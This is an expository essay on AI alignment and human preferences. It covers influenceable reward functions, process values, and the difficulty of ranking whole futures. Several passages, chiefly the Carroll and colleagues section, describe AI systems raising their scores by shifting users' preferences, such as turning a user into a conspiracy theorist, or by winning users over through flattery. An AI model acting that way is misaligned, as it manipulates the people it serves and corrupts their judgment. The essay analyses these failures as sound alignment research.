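A machine scored on how satisfied someone is can raise its score by bringing the world closer to what she wants, but also by changing her preferences to match the world. Russell warns about the second method in his book, and he later worked out the problem formally with four other researchers in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024).

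Their model extends a Markov decision process by letting the person's reward function, labeled θ, change from step to step. The assistant's action can affect both the next state of the world and the next θ. In practice θ covers whatever affects her evaluations, including beliefs and moods, because current methods for learning rewards can't separate these from preferences. Different θs can give the same step different scores, so someone has to decide which θs count. Carroll and colleagues say the assistant influences the person if her θs develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing.

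In the main example, the assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores each step with conspiracy content at −100 and each step without it at 10. Influenced Bob scores them at 100 and −100, respectively. The totals over ten steps, starting with natural Bob, are as follows.

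| Plan | Scored by natural Bob | Scored by influenced Bob | Each step scored by Bob as he is then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Always show conspiracies | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

The last column describes a recommender system that developers train over many steps to maximize clicks. The assistant loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each of the other nine, because by then the man likes what it gives him. Influencing him becomes the better choice once the plan lasts at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for worlds with two reward functions and a one-way, predictable change between them. If the person could score better on average after the change than she ever could without it, the best plan over a long enough period always includes changing her.

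Of the eight objectives compared, several fail in the case of Derek, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being one.

| Objective | How it scores a plan | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person as she is then | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
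| Final reward | Every step by the person as she ends up | Does the same to Bob, even in a one-step plan |
| Initial reward | Every step by the person as she started | Locks in her starting views, and keeps Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | By the selves she would have had without the assistant | Keeps Derek an unhappy poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only for plans that don't influence her | Often allows nothing except inaction |
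| Myopic reward | Only the next step | Serves clickbait, which costs her trust later |
| Privileged reward | By one θ that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and the plan may still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Allows only plans that every possible self finds at least as good as inaction, and picks one that no other such plan improves on | Often allows nothing except inaction |

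The failure of initial reward is the most surprising, because an assistant that ignores all later preferences gains nothing directly by making them easier to satisfy. But satisfying a person's initial preferences may require a life that changes her. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences, it will work to keep him one and push him back if he drifts away. Final reward resembles a common way of training chatbots, in which developers use people's judgments of finished answers. This rewards answers that win the reader over by flattery as well as answers that are right.

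Someone might object that the Bob example depends on arbitrary numbers. If natural Bob hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should give it a penalty large enough to outweigh all the later gains. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and each would keep raising his numbers to outweigh the other's. They use tiny examples and assume that the assistant knows every possible θ and how each arises. Such examples can show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would in real use.

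They also argue that no formula of this kind could be right everywhere. In one example, Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she's tired, but once energized she wants them, even for times when she'll be tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so any objective that uses only the scores and the way θ changes must treat the two alike. Yet many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. They distinguish the cases by something the model leaves out, perhaps how the change works on each person or whether each agreed to it.

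A ranking of whole futures could include that information. Carroll and colleagues prove that adding the history to the state, the remedy from the holiday example, still works for any utility over whole futures if the history records the person's changing θs. So preference change doesn't prevent anyone from writing down such a ranking, but it is hard to say whose ranking it should be.

### Preferences that vary on a fixed schedule

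*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives up the fixed θ without facing this problem. In its model, the person may have a new θ in every round. The model could easily represent Harriet, whose prices for paperclips differ between weekdays and weekends.

The paper gives efficient learning methods for both players and compares their total reward with 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies could have earned in hindsight. Over T rounds, the shortfall grows no faster than roughly T to the power ¾, so multiplying the number of rounds by 10,000 cuts the bound on the average shortfall per round to about a tenth. If the players start with a shared code for interpreting her actions, the exponent falls from ¾ to ½. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger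 fraction of the best fixed pair's reward unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

These guarantees depend on the whole sequence of θs being fixed before play begins, so preferences can change but the assistant can't affect them. That excludes Bob, whose θ tomorrow depends on what the assistant shows him today. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on learning when an adversary can choose each θ in response to earlier rounds. Their game also scores each round only by that round's θ, which is the real-time objective. This is harmless here because the assistant can't influence θ. But it means that the woman's ranking at 30 doesn't count in scoring what happens when she is 60, so the game never weighs her two rankings against each other.

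### Preferences about how preferences change

Russell proposes that machines should learn which processes of preference change people find acceptable, rather than which changes. If Harriet says that she wants to want less cake, he thinks she already prefers a future with less cake and needs help acting on that preference. But she might also think that traveling widely, joining a lively intellectual community or spending time alone in reflection would improve her preferences, without expecting them to change in any particular direction. Russell calls such processes preference-neutral and compares them to experiments, which people run because they don't know the result. Neutrality isn't enough to make a process acceptable, since a blow to the head might also change someone's preferences unpredictably.

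This would distinguish Bob from Diana if Bob objects to a stream of conspiracy theories and Diana signed up for the trainer. Carroll and colleagues' basic model can't represent the difference directly, but they suggest extending it so that a reward function can score the transition from one θ to another.

However, preferences about processes can change too. After a few months on a conspiracy forum, Bob may describe it as the kind of lively intellectual community that improves people. Pettigrew raises a similar difficulty for using preferences about preferences to decide. These higher-order preferences often shift along with the preferences they are supposed to judge, and appealing to a still higher level may only repeat the problem.

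Callard's student doesn't fit the proposal either. Her class isn't neutral, because she wants to change in a definite direction. Her desire also isn't much like wanting less cake, because she can't yet say fully what she hopes to value.

Neutrality also depends on what Harriet expects, and a capable assistant may predict effects that she can't. Suppose she approves of travel in general and leaves the destination to her assistant, which predicts that a year in one city would make her more religious and a year in another less so. Once it tells her this, neither trip is neutral for her. If it chooses without telling her, it decides whether she becomes more or less religious without her knowledge, through a process she approved. Requiring her consent after the assistant has shared its predictions seems safer than requiring neutrality, and it would let the music student take her class. It would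 also let Fernando sign his pledge, even though his later self, who will have to keep it, would object.

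## The objection that people care how a future comes about

People can care how a result comes about as well as what it is. Suppose Harriet wants to beat her brother at chess, but would rather lose than win because Robbie whispered the moves. If her kitchen needs painting, she wants Robbie to ask before he starts, even if he already knows that she'll agree and which color she'll pick. Her consent matters to her even though asking changes neither her preferences nor the result. She wants to keep her promise to drive a neighbor to the station, although a taxi would get him there just as fast. When her family divides up her grandmother's furniture, she would rather get the second-best table in a fair draw than the best one in a draw her uncle rigged.

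The objection is that a ranking of outcomes leaves out process values, which concern how an outcome comes about. Suppose Harriet wants to win a game but also cares how she wins. If Robbie, her robot, knows only that she prefers winning to losing, he will whisper the moves to her.

### Sen's comfortable chair

Economists usually describe an outcome by what people end up with. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Amartya Sen gives the example of a guest at a garden party who spots the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host led her to it, but she won't rush to take it herself. If the outcome is just the chair she ends up in, then by sitting somewhere else she seems to have chosen a chair she likes less.

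Sen calls the end result alone the "culmination outcome", which here is who sits where. A "comprehensive outcome" also includes the process of choice, such as who did the choosing. The guest looks inconsistent only if she is ranking culmination outcomes. If she is ranking comprehensive outcomes, she can put being seated in the best chair by the host first, picking an ordinary chair herself second, and taking the best chair herself last. When she has to choose her own chair, an ordinary one is then the best option open to her.

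### The experience machine and the order of events

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like. Someone using it would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend, but she would be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick expects most readers to refuse to plug in, and concludes that people want to do certain things and not just feel as if they were doing them.

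Part of that reluctance may come from attachment to the life one already has. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the question by asking students to imagine they were already in such a machine and could leave. When they knew almost nothing about the life outside, roughly half chose to stay. So Nozick's intuition is less universal than he thought, but many people still prefer a real life to a pleasant imitation.

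In Russell's film test, the novelist's film and the film of the woman in the tank are identical if they show only how each life feels from the inside. The viewer can tell them apart only if the films also show things the person living the life never finds out.

David Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time*, argues that the value of a life also depends on the order of events in it. Most people think a life that begins with deprivation and a troubled youth and then improves is better than one that has the good years first and then declines, even if the good and bad moments in each add up to the same total. Dorsey (2015) makes a more cautious claim about Simpson, whose life ends in a terrible downfall, and Nospmis, whose life is the mirror image of Simpson's. Nospmis's life may not be better overall, but its upswing is something good that Simpson's life lacks.

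A discounted sum of rewards can rank a declining life above an improving one, even for someone who prefers the improving one. Suppose four periods score 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the improving life and 8, 6, 4 and 2 in the declining one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the improving life totals about 16.3 and the declining one about 18.1. Some philosophers think a life is only as good as its moments, whatever their order. Even if they are right about what is good for people, someone can still prefer the improving life, and a theory of preferences has to allow for that.

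### Evidence on procedures

*Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer 2003) reviews evidence that people get well-being from the processes they live and act under, apart from any results. *Beyond outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer 2005) distinguishes three sources of procedural utility: institutions, activities that people value in themselves, and the way others treat them. Harriet's furniture draw is an example of the first, her chess game of the second, and her wish to be consulted about the kitchen of the third.

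Job satisfaction is one measure. In data from Britain, Germany and Switzerland, self-employed people were more satisfied with their work than employees, even after researchers allowed for pay, hours and many other differences. Frey and colleagues interpret this as a preference for independence over hierarchy. They admit that nobody can hold every other feature of a job constant, and that the freedom of being one's own boss could itself count as an outcome.

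Researchers also compared life satisfaction across Swiss cantons, using more than 6,000 interviews. Some cantons give citizens much more power than others to propose laws and call referendums. People in those cantons were more satisfied with their lives, but the effect was about three times as large for citizens as for foreigners, who live under the same policies but can't vote. This comparison only partly separates the effect of having the right to take part from the effect of the policies that result, since citizens may vote for policies that suit citizens.

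Behavior provides some evidence too. When a court-ordered arbitrator proposes a settlement, the parties can accept it or go to trial. Their view of the procedure's fairness predicted their decision better than how favorable the settlement was. In a survey of 900 people about where to put an unwanted facility, 79% found negotiation an acceptable way to decide, while 39% said the same of a referendum and 32% of a lottery. No more than 20% accepted any method based on prices.

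Some reactions to how an outcome comes about don't reflect values that an assistant should respect. *Process Utility and the Effect of Inaction Frames* reports that people's preferences can reverse depending on whether they get the same outcome by acting or by doing nothing. Someone who keeps her default phone contract may value not having to act, or the way the company presented the choice may have swayed her. The studies of satisfaction also don't establish what people prefer, because a self-employed person can be happier in her work than an employee and still prefer a salary.

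### A whole future contains its own history

Frey and colleagues anticipate the reply that a procedure is just another outcome. They accept that economists can count anything people value as an outcome, but point out that economic models usually include only instrumental results such as income.

The whole-future convention avoids this fault because a whole future includes everything that happens in it. A win with whispered moves and a win without them are therefore different futures. Harriet can rank an unaided win first, an unaided loss second and a win with Robbie's help third. The payoff formula in an assistance game can represent this ranking because each reward depends on the robot's action as well as the human's. For the formula to account for promises, the state must record them, just as it had to record the first of the two holidays.

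Russell replies in an endnote that if you prefer A to B, but prefer B to getting A with the machine's help, then the machine shouldn't help you get A. Not helping doesn't override your preference for A over B, because you didn't want A with the machine's help.

Finding out about a process value can make it harder to satisfy, though. Suppose Robbie asks the guest at the garden party whether she wants him to have the host lead her to the best chair. If she says yes, she has in effect asked for the best chair, which she was trying to avoid doing. The film test avoids this problem because the viewer's choice isn't part of either film. A real assistant's question does become part of the person's future, so the assistant may have to rely on what it has learned about her in other situations.

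Russell makes an exception for help that the person couldn't detect. That exception is right for some people and wrong for others. Suppose Harriet's utilities are 10 for an unaided win, 6 for an unaided loss and 2 for a win with help. Robbie could help her win by sending her brother distracting messages at critical moments, and she would never know. The win would be worth 10 to her if she only wants to feel that she won by herself, but 2 if she wants actually to have done so. In the second case, Robbie would leave her worse off than an unaided loss would, even though she would be happy with the result.

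Russell's own account of preferences counts against a general exception, because it includes hypothetical choices. If Harriet watched a film of each game, including any messages to her brother, she could choose the game without them. So she can have a preference about secret help even if she never detects any. Undetectable help is therefore acceptable only if the person doesn't mind it. Robbie can't learn whether Harriet minds from her reactions, because she doesn't react to things she never notices. He would have to ask her in advance how she feels about secret help in general, and a machine scored on how pleased she seems would have no reason to ask.

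### Restating duties as rankings of outcomes

Moral philosophers have had a similar argument about duties. Consequentialists judge actions by how good their outcomes are. Promises seem to be a counterexample. If broken promises are bad, one is surely better than two, yet most people think it is wrong to break a promise even to stop two other people from breaking theirs.

James Dreier, in "Structures of Normative Theories" (1993), and Douglas Portmore, in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), show how a consequentialist can accommodate the duty. Each person gets her own ranking, which puts a world where she breaks one promise below a world where others break two. Portmore's general method is to take whatever makes actions right or wrong according to a moral theory and count it as making outcomes better or worse. The same actions are then right or wrong under the new theory as under the old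 one.

If this works for every moral theory, calling a theory consequentialist doesn't distinguish it from any other. Campbell Brown's "Consequentialize This" (2011) argues that it doesn't. He requires a consequentialist to use one ranking for everybody, which excludes the duty about promises. His definition also excludes theories with true dilemmas, in which everything a person could do is wrong, and theories whose verdicts in different situations can't all come from a single ranking.

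The first of these limits doesn't restrict the whole-future convention, because the convention already gives each person her own ranking. The second doesn't either, because someone who thinks all her options are wrong can still prefer one of them. But promises give another reason to tie each ranking to a particular time, even if the person's values never change. Suppose Harriet won't break a promise today even to avoid breaking two next week. If Robbie's model just counts her broken promises, he will advise her to break today's. To represent her correctly, he needs one ranking for today that puts futures where she breaks today's promise last, and another for next week that puts futures where she breaks next week's promises last.

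Portmore's recipe also derives the ranking from the duties. An assistant instead has to infer what a person cares about from what she does. Knowing that some ranking fits her duties doesn't help it find out what those duties are.

### Rankings that fit any behavior

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows that some ranking fits any behavior. Suppose a rule specifies what an agent will do after each possible history. If the agent gets 1 point whenever it follows the rule and 0 points otherwise, following the rule earns the highest possible score. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximizes a utility function that rewards twitching. Shah therefore calls the claim that an agent maximizes some such function "vacuous". He was arguing about whether an intelligent machine must have goals, but his construction applies to people too.

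Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), gives the example of a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If she is ranking cities and could have stayed put, her preferences are circular. If she is ranking whole journeys, she may simply prefer the $150 round trip to staying in San Francisco. Similarly, Russell's pizza customer might find an evening of swapping pizzas worth three cents.

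This is a problem for anyone who uses the reply about process values to defend the convention. If a description of the future can include anything, people's choices can't show that their preferences are intransitive. But the choices can't be evidence that people have a transitive ranking either, because any choices would have fitted one.

Grace (2021) replies to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that agents still have incentives to become more coherent. An agent that keeps paying to travel in circles has less money for anything else it wants. It could still value the round trips themselves, but the incentives suggest that some rankings are more likely than others, and a machine trying to learn someone's preferences needs to know which.

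### What Robbie can learn from a cup of tea

Suppose Robbie sees Harriet buy tea instead of coffee on Monday. She may like tea more, or her utility function may give 1 to one exact sequence of purchases that starts with tea on Monday and 0 to every other sequence. Both hypotheses made Monday's purchase certain, so seeing it gives Robbie no reason to favor either.

Over 11 days there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible sequences of tea and coffee, and for each sequence there is a utility function that rewards only that one. Suppose Robbie considers only these functions and thinks them equally likely. If she buys tea on Monday, he can rule out half of them. Of the 1,024 that remain, 512 reward tea on Tuesday and 512 reward coffee, so he has no idea what she'll buy next. If she buys tea ten days in a row, two functions remain, one for each drink on the last day, and he still thinks there is a 50% chance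 that she'll choose coffee.

Now suppose Robbie starts by giving a 1% chance to the hypothesis that Harriet prefers tea and always buys it, and divides the other 99% equally among the 2,048 functions. After ten teas, the first hypothesis has a probability of about 91%. Robbie can keep the strange functions as long as he starts with a reasonable amount of belief in an ordinary one. The assumption that Harriet ranks whole futures doesn't give him that starting belief.

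A general preference for simple explanations isn't enough either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who showed that simplicity can't separate plausible accounts of a person from implausible ones that predict the same behavior. For instance, if Harriet always buys tea rather than coffee, she might like tea, or she might love coffee and always choose the drink she likes less. Both hypotheses predict her purchases perfectly and are about equally simple, but if Robbie wants to bring her a drink, he should bring tea under the first and coffee under the second. He needs an assumption about how people choose as well as one about what they are likely to want.

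### Limits on what a future may contain

One way to give rankings more content is to let people rank only snapshots of the world at a single moment. Ngo objects that this excludes reasonable goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years, and a snapshot of any one moment might not contain enough information to show whether she succeeded. Shah suggested the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that she had played the rest. The restriction would also exclude goals such as keeping a promise or winning without help.

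Snapshots don't fully solve the problem, because the world is never in exactly the same state twice. Ngo's traveler gets back to San Francisco older and with new memories. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, the second choice gives her an ice cream and a memory of having refused one. People normally ignore such differences, but the axioms don't require them to. Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor guide to real behavior. He later added that he was no longer confident in his definitions, though he stood by his broad argument.

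A designer could instead list the features of a future that may affect its rank. For Harriet's chess games, the list might contain the result (win or loss) and the help she had (none, known or secret), which makes six kinds of game. Some choices would then fit no ranking, such as strictly preferring an unaided loss to a win with known help on Saturday and the reverse on Sunday. But the designer may have forgotten a feature that matters to her. Perhaps she preferred the win with help on Sunday because she was showing her niece how Robbie works. If the designer adds a new feature every time a choice doesn't fit, the model will again fit any choices.

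John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) proposes counting two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to climbing in the Alps because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers the Alps to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the climb. If it is rational to care about cowardice, then staying at home after turning down the Alps is a different outcome from merely staying at home, and his preferences are not circular.

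This principle excludes whims and requires somebody to decide what it is rational to care about. That is awkward for Russell, who follows Harsanyi in leaving such questions to the person. An assistant could instead ask Maurice whether the difference matters to him. He might make up an excuse for an inconsistent choice, but his answer would imply a prediction. If staying at home is cowardly whenever he could go climbing, then he should choose Rome when all three options are open. If he stays at home, either he or the assistant has misunderstood what he cares about.

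## The objection that no one could rank so many futures

An assistant can ask Maurice to compare Rome, the Alps and staying at home because there are only three options, but it can't ask anyone to compare every pair of whole futures. The objection that nobody could rank so many futures could mean any of four things: that there are too many futures to list, that each contains too much detail to imagine, that some comparisons would take too long to work out, or that a complete description wouldn't use the terms in which people think. These claims need different answers, and some of them could be true even if a person has a ranking.

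### How quickly the futures multiply

Suppose a woman chooses pasta, curry or fish for dinner every evening. Each evening's choice triples the number of possible futures, so there are 2,187 different weeks of dinners and about 206 trillion different 30-day months. For a year, there are about 10¹⁷⁴ possibilities, more than the 10¹⁷⁰ or so positions that Russell gives for the board game Go.

If her preferences are transitive, she doesn't have to compare every pair. The 2,187 weeks form about 2.4 million pairs, but with a good sorting method she could rank them all by comparing about 22,000 pairs. That would be tedious but possible, whereas no sorting method would let her rank 10¹⁷⁴ possible years.

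Russell makes a similar estimate for an entire life. The brain can send a command to each of about 600 muscles roughly ten times a second, which makes about 6,000 commands a second and, at most, about 20 trillion in a lifetime. If each command were a choice between only two options, the number of possible lives would have about six trillion digits.

To show how little computing power helps, he imagines a laptop that runs at the limits of physics, which the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated. It is a billion trillion trillion times faster than the fastest real computer. If it spent a year listing every possible sequence of English words, it would reach only eleven-word sequences. With a vocabulary of 200,000 words, for example, adding a twelfth word would make the list 200,000 times longer.

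### Bad choices and missing preferences

Russell concludes from these figures, as he does from people's mistakes at chess, that people often act against their own preferences because the decisions are too hard, not because they have no preferences. In Go, for example, nobody can search all the positions for the best move, but any player can say which of two finished games she would rather have played. Similarly, a person taking the film test only has to compare two lives, not find the best possible one.

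People cope by planning in large steps. Russell estimates that doing a PhD takes about a trillion muscle movements, but a student starts with a few abstract steps, such as choosing a university and getting a visa, and fills in the details later. While carrying out one step, she ignores almost everything else she could do. Russell says that when he is halfway through typing a sentence, it never occurs to him to burn down his house for the insurance money. A machine that assumed he had considered and rejected every alternative would infer preferences from choices he never made.

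The rules of Go determine who has won any finished game, even though the game is hard to play well. Similarly, a person could have a ranking of all possible futures and still choose badly. But nobody has found a corresponding rule for lives, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone has such a ranking. The huge number of futures is therefore weak evidence for or against one.

### Preferences that are too costly to check

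A stronger objection is that some preferences are hard to apply even to two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers road networks on which a traveling salesperson can complete a short enough round trip. Suppose she wants a driver to be able to visit 20 towns and return home in under 500 kilometers. There are about 60 million billion possible round trips. Clever methods avoid trying them all, but nobody knows a method guaranteed to be fast for every large network, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

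Every network either has a short enough route or doesn't, so her ranking has no gap, though she may be unable to find out what it is. An assistant could help by finding a route of 480 kilometers, which she could check by adding up the distances. Showing her that no route is short enough would generally be much harder.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a person could have such preferences. But they argue that people have limited time and memory, so a utility function that nobody could feasibly calculate is a less plausible description of what someone wants. This is a reason to expect human preferences to have a simpler structure.

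In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, the economist Camara (2021) works out what that structure would have to be. He considers someone who makes many decisions at once, such as an investor choosing among dozens of assets. Her choices are rational if they maximize the expected value of some utility function. They are tractable if a computer program could make them in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows at most polynomially with the length of the options' descriptions.

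An investor who cares only about her average total income can consider each asset separately. If she is averse to risk, the problem is harder, because an asset that loses money when the others gain can be worth buying as insurance. If she can buy or skip each of 30 assets, there are about a billion combinations. Camara proves, assuming a widely held conjecture about computation, that no program can always find the best combination quickly for a risk-averse investor of this kind.

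More generally, his first theorem covers people who care about all their decisions in the same way, as an investor cares equally about a dollar from any asset. Their choices can be both rational and tractable only if their utility is a sum,

u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ),

with one term for each decision. The woman choosing dinners fits this formula if she just adds up how much she likes each meal. She can then plan the best year by choosing her favorite dish every evening. She doesn't fit it if, like the woman with the two holidays, she cares about variety.

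Choosing like this, without considering how decisions interact, is called narrow bracketing. In a 1981 experiment that Camara cites, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. In the experiment, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices would have given a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way.

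Camara's later theorems allow for some interactions. For example, someone choosing where to live, how much sunscreen to buy and whether to buy a winter coat can work out the best purchases for each place and then choose the place. The method stays fast only if the interactions are sparse enough that she never has to keep too many decisions in mind at once.

These theorems don't show that people's real preferences are simple. Camara also considers someone whose true objective has too many interactions to maximize exactly. He proves that, for many such objectives, she faces a trade-off. She can use shortcuts that guarantee her at least half of the best possible payoff, but then her choices won't maximize any single utility function. Or she can choose consistently, but then she isn't guaranteed any fraction of the best payoff, however small.

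An assistant watching her could easily misread the shortcuts as a sign that she has no consistent preferences. In this model she does have them, and her inconsistent choices satisfy them better than consistent choices would. Camara's result therefore supports Russell's view that bad choices don't imply a lack of preferences, but it also makes those preferences harder to recover from behavior. Because the limits apply to any computer program, even an assistant that learned her exact utility function would have to use shortcuts.

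In *Tractable Choice*, a shorter account from 2023, Camara answers the objection that people aren't computers. If someone could always make the choices he classifies as intractable, her choices could be used to solve problems that computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve. Another objection is that the theorems are about the worst case. Someone could use a method that takes a minute for 99% of problems and a year for the rest, and guess if the minute runs out. Camara agrees that this would be sensible, but it isn't rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. An assistant that is right 99% of the time might well be good enough, unless the other 1% includes the choices that matter most.

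### Small worlds

Even when a comparison is easy to calculate, a person can't take in every detail of two lives, so she has to simplify them. The statistician Leonard Savage discussed this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which did much to establish expected utility as a standard of rational choice. In principle, a person following his theory would choose one plan for the rest of her life after considering everything that might happen. Savage thought it ridiculous to take this literally, since nobody could plan even a picnic that way.

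He said that people instead solve problems set in a "small world", a simplified version of the full "grand world". An outcome in a small world leaves many questions open, just as "librarian" did for Alice, so it is a gamble over all the ways things could go.

Suppose Harriet is choosing between a house in a village and a house in town. She rates the village house 8 and the one in town 6. Then she remembers that her job has a 50% chance of moving, which would make the commute from the village long and lower that house's rating to 2. Later she learns that if the job moves, there is a 50% chance she can work from home, in which case the village house would still rate 8.

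| What Harriet considers | Village | Town | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two houses | 8 | 6 | Village |
| The possible commute as well | 5 | 6 | Town |
| Working from home as well | 6.5 | 6 | Village |

Each time Harriet adds a detail, her choice changes, although her preferences over fully described futures stay the same. A small world gives the right answer if the value of each outcome is the correct average over the details it leaves out. But Harriet can't check this without considering the details she was trying to leave out. Savage admitted that he had no general rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice might always depend on judgment and experience.

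The same difficulty affects Russell's films. He suggests that a person could experience compressed versions of them, but somebody has to decide what to cut, and a bad cut could reverse her choice. To cut well, a machine would already need to know much of what she cares about.

### The terms people think in

A description can include everything that matters to a person and still not help her. A record of where every atom is at every moment would include her daughter's wedding, but she wouldn't be able to find it. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, considers a related problem in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), where he imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a country he rarely hears about. He would much prefer the world without it, but he will probably rank the two about the same unless the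 AI draws his attention to the difference.

His example shows that comparing pictures may not reveal a preference, but not that the preference is missing, because he says which world he would prefer. Wentworth argues that people care about latent variables, which are things in their model of the world that they don't observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. According to *the pointers problem distilled*, a later summary, a machine that relied only on people's rankings of worlds would satisfy their estimates of what they value. It would have no reason to prevent suffering that they couldn't see.

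A better film could have a narrator who mentions the genocide. But then the machine has to identify what the narrator should mention, and its model of the world may not use the viewer's concepts. It needs to find whatever in that model corresponds to "my friend is happy", which is what Wentworth means by a pointer. Sometimes nothing in the model corresponds to what a person wants. If a woman tends her grandmother's grave to keep the ghost company, no arrangement of atoms is a future in which the ghost is less lonely. She may or may not care about keeping a family tradition even without the ghost, and her present preferences might not determine whether she does.

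Abram Demski, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), questions whether preferences should start from complete worlds. He argues against what he calls "reductive utility", the view that a person's utility is calculated from a complete description of the world at its most basic level. The desire for a bell to ring at least once, however far in the future, is easy to understand but doesn't fit this view. Even after a million years of silence, the bell could still ring the next day, so a program that reads the history from the beginning could never stop and report that the bell doesn't ring.

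Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It assigns utilities to events, such as "I move to Canada", instead of complete worlds. If an event can happen in two ways, A and B, that exclude each other, then

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)],

where P is the probability of each. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that she will move to Canada and like her job, which she values at 10, and a 10% chance that she will move and dislike it, which she values at 2. Moving is then worth (3 + 0.2)/0.4 = 8. She could also start with the 8 and think about the job only when she needs to, as long as her numbers fit the formula. She never has to reach a level of complete detail.

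A defender of the whole-future convention can reply that a person's values for events may still correspond to a utility function over complete futures. That may be true, but the function might be uncomputable, and it would be derived from her values for events. Demski describes his view as conservative, and it stays close to expected utility theory. Jeffrey's theory answers the objection about microscopic detail, but it still requires a person to rank every pair of events, so it doesn't allow the emigrant's preferential gap between staying and leaving.

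### A rule instead of a list

A person can rank futures without listing them. If the woman choosing dinners gives 3 to curry, 2 to fish and 1 to pasta, and adds up each year's scores, she can rank all 10¹⁷⁴ possible years using just those three numbers. This is probably the best reply to the objection, and critics of the convention accept much of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a list of comparisons between complete histories of the universe would take up an enormous amount of space and be almost no help with new choices. They think reward and utility functions are useful largely because they are compact.

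A rule also lets an assistant go beyond the choices it has seen. People care about far more than their behavior can show, and in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx calls the difficulty of inferring the rest the value generalization problem. He argues that human values have a structure that lets a machine infer some of them from others. For example, if a man wants his children to be healthy, a machine can infer that he wants clean water in the town they will move to next year, even if he has never thought about the water there.

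A compact rule may be wrong about her preferences. Three numbers can't represent a taste for variety, and they imply a ranking for every pair of years, even when she has no preference between the two. More numbers would allow for more complicated tastes, but the machine would need more evidence to learn them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that any way of representing preferences involves this trade-off.

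### A building assistant with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

For years, researchers studied assistance games mainly in tiny worlds with a few possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, used a much larger world. Their game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The user has a particular structure to build, and the assistant helps without being told what it is. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Choosing among ten types for each of 400 blocks is enough to give 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities.

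Robbie kept a separate probability for each of a handful of goals, but the assistant can't do this for every goal its user might have. Laidlaw and colleagues instead extended AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Their network also predicts what the user will do next and which actions will earn a reward, so the assistant can plan while it is still uncertain about the goal. If the user has built two walls, for instance, the assistant can start on a third before it knows where the windows will go.

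This assistant did better in the game than ones trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning without planning. In a study, human users needed significantly fewer actions to complete their buildings with its help. So a machine can give useful help without listing the possible goals, and a large number of goals is not in itself a reason to give up on assistance games.

The experiment provides much less evidence about the other three claims. A house is small enough for the user to look at and compare with her goal block by block. Because each block is right or wrong separately, the goal resembles the sum that Camara found easy to maximize. The user and the assistant also describe the building in the same terms. If she wanted a cozy house instead of a particular arrangement of blocks, the assistant would have to work out what she finds cozy, and she might have no preference between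 many of the houses it could build.

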